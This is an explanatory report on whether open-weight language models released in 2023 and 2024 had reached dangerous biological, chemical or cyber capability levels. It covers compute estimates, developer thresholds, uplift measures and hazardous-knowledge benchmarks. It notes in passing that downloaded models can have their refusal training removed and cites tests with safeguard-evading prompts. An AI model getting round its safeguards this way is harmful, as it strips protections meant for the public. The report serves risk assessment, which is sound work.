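# Whether open-weight AI models had reached dangerous capability levels before 2025

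## Open-weight models and the releases of 2023 and 2024

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. Between July 2023 and December 2024, Meta, the French company Mistral AI and the Chinese developers Alibaba (maker of the Qwen models) and DeepSeek published a series of open-weight language models, which produce text and computer code in reply to written requests. It is still disputed whether any of them could have meaningfully helped someone planning a biological, chemical or cyber attack. The answer depends on what the models could do, how far users could alter them, and who tested them.

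### Basic terms

A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Developers set them in two stages, which Meta describes in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across trillions of tokens of text, acquiring most of its knowledge. Post-training turns this base model into an assistant that follows instructions, and improves particular skills such as coding. It also includes refusal training, which teaches the model to decline requests for dangerous or illegal help.

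Users can make a model more useful after its release by fine-tuning it or adding scaffolding. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen data, which changes the weights. For example, a law firm might fine-tune a general model on its own contracts. Scaffolding is the tools, prompts and software that let the model search, run code and take many steps towards a goal without changing its weights.

Users can access a closed model only through its developer's servers, so the developer can watch for misuse, block requests and ban accounts. An open-weight model can run on the user's own hardware, where the developer can't see how it is used. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the cybersecurity professor Justin Cappos compares a model to a helper. He says a company controls the interaction with a closed model, while an open-weight model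 is a helper "you just get to take home and do whatever you want with".

"Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, points out that many supposedly open releases leave out the training data or the full code, so outsiders cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This hardly matters for misuse, because the weights are enough to run and adapt the model. Licence terms offer little protection against misuse. The report cites the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

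Özcan and colleagues note that anyone with the weights can also undo refusal training at little cost. An assessment of an open-weight model must therefore be based on what the model can do, not on which requests it declines.

### The main releases

One rough guide to a model's ability is its training compute: the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating point operations), that went into producing the weights. Papers often fail to report it plainly, according to Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods guide of a research institute that tracks AI development. Outsiders then estimate it, usually from a simple formula:

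training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Running the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For Llama 2 70B, with 70 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, the formula gives 8.4 × 10²³ FLOP. A second method, which multiplies chip-hours by chip speed and by the fraction of that speed achieved in training, gives 7.7 × 10²³. Epoch AI's table lists 8.1 × 10²³.

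Mixtral and the later DeepSeek models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only those active parameters. The two methods can also give different results. For DeepSeek-V3, the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, while the chip-time method gives 4.6 × 10²⁴ if the chips ran at 30% of their peak speed and 7.6 × 10²⁴ if they ran at 50%. Small differences in the compute column below therefore mean little. The three DeepSeek-V3 figures come from *Compute-intensive models*, an unsigned public table whose notes closely match Epoch's.

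The figure for Qwen2.5 72B comes from applying the formula to the 18 trillion training tokens that Alibaba reports in its *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). The last column covers only what the developer published about the model's ability to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Outside researchers later tested some of these models.

| Model | Release | Parameters | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Developer's weapons or cyber assessment |
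|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 18 July 2023 | 70 billion | 8.1 × 10²³ | Partial |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 11 December 2023 | 47 billion (12 billion active) | No estimate | None known |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 4 February 2024 | 72 billion | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | None known |
| Llama 3 70B | 18 April 2024 | 70 billion | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | Partial |
| DeepSeek-V2 | 7 May 2024 | 236 billion (21 billion active) | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | None known |
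| Qwen2 72B | 7 June 2024 | 72 billion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | None known |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 23 July 2024 | 405 billion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Qwen2.5 72B | September 2024 | 72 billion | 7.8 × 10²⁴ | None known |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 24 December 2024 | 671 billion (37 billion active) | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | None known |

The table leaves out some large releases that drew less attention. *Compute-intensive models* estimates that Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B (June 2024) and Mistral Large 2 (July 2024) each used around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than any model in the table except Llama 3.1 405B.

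### Who assessed what

Every entry in the last column other than "None known" is for a Meta model. Meta ran trials for Llama 3.1 in which volunteers planned attacks with and without the model. Its Llama 2 paper mentions weapons only briefly, within a broader account of adversarial testing. The April version of Llama 3 is also marked "Partial" because the results in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* are all for the 3.1 versions, released three months later.

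Alibaba tested Qwen2's safety with prompts likely to get past a model's safeguards, on illegal behaviour, fraud, pornography and privacy, and counted how often each model gave a harmful answer. According to the *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024), Qwen2 72B did so in 2.4% of the fraud cases and 22.9% of the pornography cases, slightly less often than the closed model GPT-4 in both. These figures measure refusals and do not cover weapons or hacking. Even a perfect score would not show what the model could do after someone had removed its refusals, which is possible with a downloadable model.

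Even less safety information is available for DeepSeek-V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes the architecture, chips, training and benchmark scores in great detail but has no section on safety. Mistral's practice had changed little by mid-2025, when Özcan and colleagues found that it had published a framework for moderating inputs but no further capability testing.

The developers' own evidence for the period is mostly about Llama, with little on early Qwen and DeepSeek models. This gap arguably matters little, since Llama 3.1 405B used roughly five times as much compute as any other model in the table. If the largest model gave attackers little help, the smaller ones presumably gave less.

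It is reasonable to argue that the earlier open-weight models lacked dangerous capabilities in chemistry and biology. Epoch AI ran many of them on the Diamond subset of GPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science on which guessing yields about 25%. Llama 2 70B scored 25%, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen1.5 72B scored 29%, Qwen2 72B and Llama 3 70B scored 38%, DeepSeek-V2 scored 42%, and Llama 3.1 405B scored 51%. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored 33%. GPQA is also a better measure than many tests of the time because few of its questions had leaked into training data. Alibaba's team found such overlap for Qwen2 in 1.0% of GPQA's questions, compared with 75.0% of those in HumanEval, a popular coding test. GPQA doesn't directly measure knowledge of weapons, but a model that scores near the guessing level is unlikely to be a capable adviser on chemistry or biology.

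The argument weakens for the last two models in the table. Alibaba claimed that Qwen2.5 72B was competitive with Llama 3.1 405B at about a fifth of its size. DeepSeek reported a GPQA score of 59.1% for V3 and described it as comparable to leading closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are the developers' own figures, and DeepSeek may not have run GPQA the same way Epoch did. Still, V3 reached this level using about an eighth of Llama 3.1's estimated compute, which suggests that compute had become a poor guide to ability by the end of 2024. Evidence about Llama 3.1 therefore gives a plausible upper limit on the capabilities of earlier models, but a much less secure one for V3, which was probably the strongest downloadable model of the period.

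### Where the period ends

*Compute-intensive models* dates the release of DeepSeek-V3 to 24 December 2024. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that works through a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, followed on 20 January 2025. R1 falls outside the period, but external tests of it are relevant to how quickly open models caught up with closed ones.

The cutoff at the start of 2025 is somewhat awkward for DeepSeek's R1, though. DeepSeek built R1 by training V3 further, using an estimated 6.1 × 10²³ FLOP, about 13% of the compute V3 itself had needed. It had also used models from the R1 series to improve V3's reasoning in post-training. Anyone who downloaded V3 in the last week of December therefore had most of what went into R1, apart from the training method, which DeepSeek described only in January.

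People may be able to get more out of an open-weight model for years after its release as fine-tuning and scaffolding improve. The fair standard for judging whether these models were dangerous before 2025 is therefore what a determined user could have obtained from them by the end of 2024 with the methods of the time.

### Why the answer matters

In July 2025 Özcan and colleagues wrote that the world had not yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, and warned against taking this as evidence of safety. Whether it is evidence of safety depends on how capable the models were. If Llama 3.1 and its contemporaries could tell a would-be attacker little more than a search engine could, the absence of attacks would be expected and would not show that the stronger models released later were safe.

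If some of these models could already have guided an untrained person through the difficult parts of an attack, something other than the models' limitations held people back. Perhaps very few people wanted to carry out such an attack, or materials and laboratory skill were still the obstacle. The absence of known attacks would then be limited evidence that open release is less dangerous than its critics feared.

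The answer also matters now, because nobody can recall weights after publication. A developer that discovers its closed model is dangerous can add filters or withdraw the model. Meta and DeepSeek cannot do this for Llama 3.1 and V3, because copies are on machines that neither company controls. If either model was dangerous in 2024, it still is, unless defences against the relevant attacks have improved.

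## What counts as a dangerous capability level

People who call an AI model dangerous can mean four things. The model may have a capability, such as answering virology questions that would normally need a specialist. It may provide uplift, meaning that people do better at a harmful task with it than with the resources they would otherwise have. It may raise the risk of an attack, which also depends on how many people want to carry one out, what materials they can get and how well others can defend against them. Or someone may already have misused it.

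A model can give expert-level instruction without making non-experts' attack plans much better. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) tested a pre-release model from Amazon's perspective as a developer. They had 527 non-experts write plans for fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks, some with access to the model and others with only an ordinary search engine. Specialists then scored the plans without knowing which ones the model had helped with. They rated the model's instruction as equal to an expert's or better in 69% of the chemical cases and 19% of the biological ones, yet only the radiological plans improved enough to meet the study's test for uplift.

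Uplift on paper doesn't translate directly into risk either. Nobody carried out these plans, so the specialists could only estimate whether they would work.

Known misuse is the most direct evidence of danger, but it comes too late to help in deciding whether to release a model. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) wrote that they knew of no evidence that malicious users had successfully used open models to automate the search for software vulnerabilities. But they found documented harm from open image generators, which people had used to make sexual images of others without their consent.

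### Ratios and differences

Researchers can express uplift as a ratio or as a difference:

ratio = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it

difference = success rate with the model − success rate without it

The two measures can rank the same models in opposite orders, as these invented figures show.

| Success rate without the model | Success rate with the model | Ratio | Difference | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
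|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.5% | 2.5 | 1.5 points | 15 |
| 40% | 60% | 1.5 | 20 points | 200 |

The difference is the better measure for estimating harm. A simple estimate is:

expected harm = number of attempts × success rate × harm per successful attack

If the number of attempts and the harm per attack stay the same, the extra harm depends on the difference alone.

The ratio is still useful because an attacker has to get through several stages. Suppose a model raises the chance of writing a workable plan from 40% to 60%, but the chance of completing the laboratory work stays at 5%. If the stages are independent, the chance of completing both rises from 2% to 3%. The ratio is still 1.5, but the difference has fallen from 20 percentage points to one, so a large gain in a planning exercise can mean a small gain in the chance of an attack.

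Gupta and colleagues measure improvement as a difference in scores, and count it as material only if it is statistically significant and at least 10% of the scoring scale, both when people write a plan from scratch and when they revise an existing one. On a scale of 0 to 100%, a rise from 1% to 2.5% would not qualify. This rule is demanding for biological attacks, which have rarely succeeded. The historical database they use contains 89 biological plots with an apparent intent to release an agent, and none caused 100 or more casualties. A model could triple the chance of a mass-casualty attack from such a low base and still raise it by far less than ten percentage points, although it might qualify on another score, such as the accuracy of the plan.

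Gupta and colleagues list a ratio of 2.53 for a 2025 planning trial of Claude Opus 4, a closed model from the US developer Anthropic. The ratio compares the scores that graders gave to written plans, and a plan that scores two and a half times as high isn't necessarily two and a half times as likely to work.

### How the actor, the stage and the baseline change the answer

A model that explains standard laboratory techniques could help a novice a great deal, save a trained scientist a little time and be of no use to a state programme that already employs experts. Most developers concentrate on novices. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, reports full agreement only that measuring uplift for low-skilled actors is important.

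Developers don't agree on who counts as low-skilled. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic technical background. For Amazon's biological trial, Gupta and colleagues sought people who had taken at least one relevant college-level course but had not finished a biology degree. A biology graduate would therefore count as low-skilled under Anthropic's policy but be overqualified for Amazon's trial.

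The stage matters because a model may help with one part of an attack and leave the others as hard as before. In the Amazon study, the model helped people improve the operational side of existing chemical plans but gave them no measurable help with the science. Planning is also easier to study than laboratory work. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a 2024 pilot in which eight people attempted basic biology procedures, some with a version of Claude and others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift, but everyone did surprisingly well. Tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people supposedly learn only by doing, may be less of an obstacle than many assume, though the pilot was too small and its tasks too simple to settle that.

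The baseline can change the measured uplift even when the model, the people and the task stay the same. Suppose 10% of novices can complete a task with the internet, 18% with existing AI models and 20% with a new model. The new model's uplift is 10 percentage points over the internet but only two over existing models. Developers have chosen different baselines. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic uses the online resources of 2023. Meta's baseline includes textbooks, the internet and existing AI models, which makes it harder for a new model to show any uplift.

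### The thresholds developers wrote down

A capability threshold is a level of ability at which a developer's policy requires stronger safeguards. The table gives the main biological and chemical thresholds as they stood in the first half of 2025. They come from Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum's summary of Google DeepMind's framework, and Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025), published on 3 February.

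| Developer and level | Ability that triggers it | Actor | Baseline | First version of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CBRN-3 (requires ASL-3 safeguards) | Significantly helping someone to make or obtain, and then deploy, a CBRN weapon | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background | Online resources of 2023 | September 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | Meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Late 2023 |
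| Google DeepMind, critical capability level | Significant help with scientific procedures that substantially increases the ability to cause a mass-casualty event | A low-resourced actor | None in the threshold's wording | May 2024 |
| Meta, high | Significant uplift towards a threat scenario, without enabling it | Small groups of low or moderate skill; well-resourced experts | Textbooks, the internet and existing AI models | February 2025 |
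| Meta, critical | "Uniquely" enabling a threat scenario | As for high | The scenario would not occur without this model | February 2025 |

ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) is Anthropic's set of protections against misuse and theft of the model's weights. CBRN-3 is the capability level that triggers them. People often use "ASL-3" for both, which can make a decision to apply the protections sound like a finding that the model has the capability.

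No developer in the table had published such a policy when Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. Anthropic and OpenAI had published theirs by the time Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024. OpenAI introduced its framework in late 2023, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. The framework had four levels, from Low to Critical, until OpenAI cut them to two in 2025. Google DeepMind published its policy between the releases of Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Meta signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a set of pledges by AI developers, in May 2024, but published its own thresholds only after it had released all the Llama models discussed here. Judging those models by the table therefore means applying rules that Meta had not yet adopted.

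All of these thresholds depend on words such as "significant", "meaningful" or "substantial". The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers must use their own judgement about how much uplift these words imply. Meta says the science can't yet provide definitive numbers, so senior staff approve the final assessment after consulting experts. OpenAI doesn't give a number for uplift, but it defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

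A model reaches Meta's critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If two developers released equally capable models that could each enable the same attack, that attack would not put either model at the critical level. The high level is more useful for judging open-weight releases, because significant uplift is enough for Meta to withhold a model. In its 2026 successor to the framework, Meta replaced "uniquely enable" with "substantially contribute to", which avoids much of this problem.

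The cyber thresholds focus more on what a model can do on its own. A model reaches OpenAI's High level if it removes bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities of practical importance. Meta lists the automated compromise of a well-protected corporate network among its outcomes. In May 2025 Anthropic still had no formal cyber threshold, but it had committed to keep assessing the risk.

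Crossing a threshold has different consequences for open and closed models. OpenAI can still offer a model at its High level if its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and Anthropic can do the same with ASL-3 protections. Those safeguards include controls on access and use, which a developer loses when it publishes the weights. Meta's policy is not to release a model at its high level until mitigations have reduced the risk to moderate.

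### Marginal risk

Kapoor and colleagues argue that a developer should judge an open model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what closed models and older technology already make possible. An open model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but this adds little if the same information is on Wikipedia. Their method has six steps:

1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
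2. Assess the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Assess the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
5. Consider how easily new or improved defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six incomplete. The 2023 biosecurity study among them did not establish how great the risk already was or show that open models added to it. They stress that such gaps leave a study's analysis insufficient to demonstrate a higher marginal risk, but don't make it wrong.

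Their own analysis of automated vulnerability detection found a low marginal risk, because attackers already had tools that search for weaknesses and defenders could use language models too. This conclusion assumes that defenders will keep better access to the best tools and will invest in using them. The analysis covers only one kind of cyberattack, and they note that malware would need a separate one.

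Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations with a stake in open models, including Meta and Hugging Face, which hosts models. Their demand for a baseline is still sound. They acknowledge that the method cannot weigh risks against benefits or account for unforeseen dangers.

A more serious difficulty is that small marginal risks can add up. Suppose five open models appear in turn, and each raises novices' success rate by two percentage points, taking it from 2% to 12%. Each developer could truthfully report a marginal risk of two points, yet together the models would have made success six times as likely. The Frontier Model Forum describes a "shifting goalpost", in which each new model seems to add little because the resources available for comparison have also improved. It suggests comparing models against a fixed baseline year, but warns that this may become too inflexible as the wider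 risk changes.

Both measures are legitimate, but they suit different decisions. The developer of the fifth model could prevent only the last two points by withholding it, so its decision depends on marginal risk. A government deciding whether to regulate open models needs the total of ten. The total is also the right measure of whether open-weight models had become dangerous before 2025. By marginal risk, a model could count as safe just because an equally dangerous one came out first.

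### Ruling out and ruling in

Tests can show that a model has an ability or provide enough evidence to rule it out. Often they do neither, and the developer can say only that it could not rule the ability out.

In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that its most advanced models were still too weak to pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, even without safeguards. A month later, Anthropic applied ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4. It described this as a precaution, taken because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop CBRN weapons, though it had not shown that the model could.

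Under Anthropic's policy, the company must treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it can show that the model is sufficiently far below it. It must also carry out a new comprehensive assessment when the model becomes notably more capable. Six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation methods count as such a change, because these methods can get more out of the same weights.

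Meta begins with an "absence validation test". If a model lacks the abilities a threat scenario requires, such as graduate-level knowledge of biology, Meta can conclude that it would not enable the scenario. If the model has them, Meta runs further tests, which may include uplift trials. This order is sensible because a low score on a knowledge test can be good evidence against danger, while a high score leaves it largely uncertain whether the model is dangerous.

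A trial can find no statistically significant uplift without ruling uplift out. If one of ten people succeeds at a task with the internet alone and three of ten succeed with a model, the success rate has tripled, but Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.58. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in more than half of such trials. To rule out meaningful uplift, researchers need enough participants to show that even the largest effect consistent with their results would be too small to matter. They also need to have drawn out most of what the model can do.

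### A model that helps experts but not novices

An unreliable model could, for example, raise the success rate of trained biologists from 30% to 50% but leave novices at 1%, because only the biologists can recognise and discard its wrong answers.

A model that could help only experts would not cross Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold or OpenAI's High level. Anthropic's higher threshold, CBRN-4, covers substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, and OpenAI's Critical level covers help to experts only if it enables them to develop a highly dangerous new threat. Help to a scientist working alone on a known agent would therefore fall between the levels at both companies. Meta's framework does cover well-resourced groups of experts who seek known high-impact agents. Microsoft places some help to an expert with a known threat at its Medium level, below the High level that covers help to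 less skilled people.

Gupta and colleagues exclude experts from their study because experts can already plan or execute an attack without a model. They argue that safety policies are about people whom a model newly enables. This is a reasonable way to choose participants for a trial of novices, but expert uplift can still be dangerous. For example, a model might raise an expert's chance of success from 30% to 50%, an increase of 20 percentage points.

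Whether novice or expert uplift matters more depends on how many people in each group would attempt an attack. If 200 novices tried, a model that raised their success rate from 1% to 2.5% would lead to three extra successes. A rise from 30% to 50% among trained scientists would lead to one extra success if five tried and four if 20 tried. Nobody has reliable figures for how many people in either group would try, so it is better to report expert uplift separately than to let it decide whether a model has crossed a threshold for novices.

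A workable standard for the open-weight models of 2023 and 2024 keeps the developers' focus on novices and compares every model with the same baseline, the internet without a language model. A model had reached a dangerous level in biology or chemistry if it would have given a novice a significantly better chance of carrying out a mass-casualty attack than that baseline. A novice is someone with a basic scientific education but no training in the field concerned. The test applies to the model without its refusals, and with the best fine-tuning and scaffolding available by the end of 2024. There is no agreed number for "significantly", so the size of the effect matters most at the stages that would otherwise stop the attacker. Improvement in a written plan is weaker evidence than success in the laboratory.

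For cybersecurity, OpenAI's High level is the most useful standard because it describes what a model must be able to do, regardless of the user's skill. A model that falls short of it could still raise concern by helping experts or by adding risk beyond that of existing models.

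## What hazardous-knowledge test scores show

Trials that measure uplift directly are slow and expensive, and researchers can't ethically let a volunteer finish a weapon. Much of the published evidence about open-weight models therefore comes from proxy benchmarks, which are tests that stand in for a dangerous task. These tests cost little to run on any downloadable model, so outsiders have been able to test models such as Mixtral and Qwen2.5, whose developers published no weapons or cyber assessment. Interpreting the scores is much harder than running the tests.

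### How researchers built WMDP

The main public test of this kind is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) describes 3,668 four-option multiple-choice questions, of which 1,273 cover biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000. Governments and AI companies already had tests of hazardous ability but kept them private, so outsiders couldn't repeat them.

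A public test on how to make weapons would help people make them, so Li and colleagues sort knowledge into three levels. The lowest is what any student of biology or computing learns, such as the function of mitochondria. The highest is instructions for making or using a weapon. WMDP covers the level in between, which is expert knowledge that leads to, is closely related to or forms part of the dangerous kind. For example, a question about one component of a cyberweapon tests part of what an attacker would need without supplying the rest.

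At least two experts from different organisations checked every question. Two more checked each biology and chemistry question for sensitive information, and lawyers reviewed the set against US export controls. The questions cover the stages of an attack unevenly. About 62% of the cyber questions are about finding vulnerabilities and turning them into attacks, which Li and colleagues consider the hardest stage in many cases.

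The scoring method suits open-weight models. The researchers compare the probabilities the model assigns to the letters A, B, C and D, and count the most probable letter as its answer. Because the model doesn't have to write a response, refusal training has little effect on the score.

### Correcting for guessing

A model that knew nothing would score about 25% on WMDP, so raw scores make every model look more knowledgeable than it is. The usual correction assumes that a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and picks at random on the rest:

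score = *k* + (1 − *k*) × 25%

Solving for *k*, with the score in percentage points, gives the corrected score:

*k* = (score − 25) ÷ 75

The table applies this to the published scores of six open-weight models and of GPT-4, which Li and colleagues included as an upper bound. Zephyr-7B is a fine-tuned version of a small Mistral model, and Yi-34B comes from the Chinese company 01.AI. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), a study of the hidden dangers of open models, reports the Qwen2.5 scores, which are for the models as Alibaba released them.

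| Model | Year | Biology | Biology, corrected | Cyber | Cyber, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 2023 | 63.7% | 52% | 44.0% | 25% |
| Yi-34B | 2023 | 75.3% | 67% | 49.7% | 33% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2023 | 74.8% | 66% | 52.0% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 2024 | 51% | 35% | 34% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2024 | 75% | 67% | 53% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 2024 | 84% | 79% | 63% | 51% |
| GPT-4 (closed) | 2023 | 82.2% | 76% | 55.3% | 40% |

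The correction divides each difference by 0.75, which widens every gap by a third. Mixtral trailed GPT-4 by 7.4 points in biology before the correction and by about 10 after it. Mixtral still had 87% of GPT-4's corrected score in biology and 89% in cyber. The raw cyber gap of 3.3 points is barely larger than chance could produce with that number of questions.

On this measure, the best open models of 2023 already had most of GPT-4's knowledge of subjects close to biological weapons, and Qwen2.5 72B matched GPT-4 by September 2024. GPT-4 was 18 months old by then, so Qwen2.5 may still have trailed the best closed models of its time.

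Llama 3.1 405B probably ranks near Qwen2.5 72B. In Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which compares 18 models, the two scored within five points of each other on GPQA Diamond, a broad knowledge exam and four tests of cybersecurity knowledge. DeepSeek-V3 is harder to place because the laboratory tested an improved version from March 2025. Its GPQA score of 69.7% is probably higher than the original December 2024 release would have achieved.

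### How much of the score is knowledge

The smallest model in the table has half a billion parameters, less than a hundredth as many as Qwen2.5 72B. After the correction, it still appears to know the answers to a third of the biology questions, which is hard to believe.

The likely cause is the assumption that a model without the answer picks at random from all four options. A model that could rule out two options as implausible on every question and guessed between the other two would score about 50%. The formula would convert that score to a knowledge rate of one third, although the model had guessed every answer.

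*Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of models trained without hazardous biology texts, found direct evidence of such shortcuts. It showed three other models the answer options without the questions, then set aside the questions whose answers these models could still guess. This left 868 of the 1,273 biology questions.

This allows an estimate of how much shortcuts could have inflated the scores. If Mixtral had answered all 405 discarded questions correctly, it would have got about 63% of the remaining ones right, or 51% after correction. GPT-4 would have got 74%, or 65% after correction. On that assumption, the corrected gap between the two models grows from 10 points to about 14.

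These are the lowest figures the published scores allow, and the true ones are probably higher, because neither model is likely to have got every discarded question right. A model may also pick the right option without seeing the question because it recognises the only true statement among the four, which requires knowledge.

### Tests of laboratory skill

WMDP mostly tests whether a model can recognise a fact, but someone growing a virus also has to work out why an experiment failed. LAB-Bench, published in 2024, comes closer to testing that skill. According to *K-Bench* (2026), a later test of scientific agents, LAB-Bench covers reasoning about scientific literature, understanding laboratory protocols, manipulating biological sequences and interpreting figures. A 2026 successor, LABBench2, replaces multiple choice with written answers and sets the tasks in more realistic contexts.

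ProtocolQA is the most relevant part. Test-takers see a published laboratory protocol with a serious error added, along with the result of following the flawed version, and must say how to fix it. OpenAI turned 108 of these questions into short-answer questions for the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which covers its open-weight models of August 2025. Nineteen scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience took the same test. The median scientist scored 42%, and the "consensus" baseline was 54%. Every model in OpenAI's comparison scored below both.

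For Llama 3.1, the nearest equivalent is a task in which Shanghai AI Lab had 18 models troubleshoot biological protocols and identify experimental errors. The lab rated the models green, its lowest level of concern, on this task and yellow, an early warning, on hazardous biological knowledge. Each rating covers the whole group, including stronger closed models, so neither measures Llama 3.1 in particular. But they suggest that the models' knowledge was ahead of their troubleshooting skill.

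The Virology Capabilities Test is a harder test of the same skill. SecureBio, a US non-profit, built it from 322 questions about problems in virology experiments. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, about three dozen leading experts took portions of the test in 2025 and averaged 22%. By 2026 the latest models scored 55% to 61% on their own, about as well as teams of top virologists.

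An expert average of 22% is better than random guessing. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the questions as multiple choice with more than one possible correct option. If a question has five options and one or more of them may be correct, there are 31 possible answers, so a random guess will be completely correct about 3% of the time.

Scores from different versions of the test aren't directly comparable. To evaluate gpt-oss, OpenAI used 350 SecureBio questions on which humans averaged 40%. Every model it tested beat that average, and its closed model o3 did best. An open-weight model had therefore outscored the average human expert on a version of the test by August 2025.

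It is unclear whether any open-weight model could have done so by the end of 2024. Llama 2, Mixtral, Llama 3, Llama 3.1, the Qwen models up to Qwen2.5 72B, DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-V3 have no known score on the full test. SecureBio ran its expert trial after all of them had been released, and the test includes images that these text-only models can't read. Researchers could run the text-only questions on them, because their weights are available.

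### From a high score to uplift

To argue that a model with a high WMDP score would give a novice uplift, one has to accept five further claims:

1. The model answers correctly because it knows the subject.
2. A model that knows these answers also knows the more dangerous material nearby.
3. The model can apply its knowledge to a user's problem, and the user can act on the reply.
4. The user could not easily have got the same help from the internet.
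5. Lack of knowledge would otherwise have stopped the user.

A model can score well without knowing the subject if the answer options reveal the correct answer or if it has memorised the material. Li and colleagues acknowledge that many biology questions come from open-access papers that were probably in the models' training data. Newer models may also have been trained on the questions themselves, which have been public since March 2024. Training on the published questions can't explain the scores of Zephyr, Yi and Mixtral, which came out in 2023, but it could have raised those of Qwen2.5 and its successors.

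Whether a model has memorised its answers matters less for measuring uplift than for measuring intelligence. A user who needs a fact about a virus is helped just as much by a model that memorised it as by one that understands it. Understanding matters more when an experiment fails in a way that no paper describes. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* tests this with three troubleshooting questions on each of 52 protocols, selected from a larger set that experts had carried out themselves and that were not online. The questions concentrate on the physical steps that depend on tacit knowledge.

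Li and colleagues tested whether WMDP stands in for more dangerous knowledge by altering models' weights until they scored close to guessing on it. The models then also did worse on a private set of more sensitive questions. This is evidence of a connection, but the method also removed a lot of ordinary knowledge. Yi-34B fell from 57.2% to 22.3% on a standard virology exam, slightly worse than guessing, so the private scores may have fallen because the models had forgotten virology in general. Even so, a model that knows no virology probably can't help someone misuse it.

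The weakest step in inferring danger from these scores is the assumption that a model can use what it knows. In Shanghai AI Lab's cyber tests, knowledge scores gave almost no indication of which models could do so. On CyberMetric, a test of security knowledge, Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.8%, Qwen2.5 72B 88.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model, 93.0%. On practical tasks that involved attacking and defending test systems without human help, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 scored zero, while Claude scored 41.7%.

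Users also don't get the full benefit of a model's knowledge. On the virology test, novices with access to language models averaged 28%, about half of what the latest models scored alone. The novices may have used weaker models, so the comparison isn't exact. But a novice may ask the wrong question or fail to tell a correct answer from a plausible mistake.

The internet baseline is an even bigger problem for WMDP. Li and colleagues say that several of its biology topics consist mainly of knowledge that a low-skilled person can readily find in routine online sources. On those topics, a high score shows that the model can replace a search engine. The model may save time, and Shanghai AI Lab argues that models can also explain expert ideas in language outsiders understand, but a multiple-choice test doesn't measure how well a model explains things.

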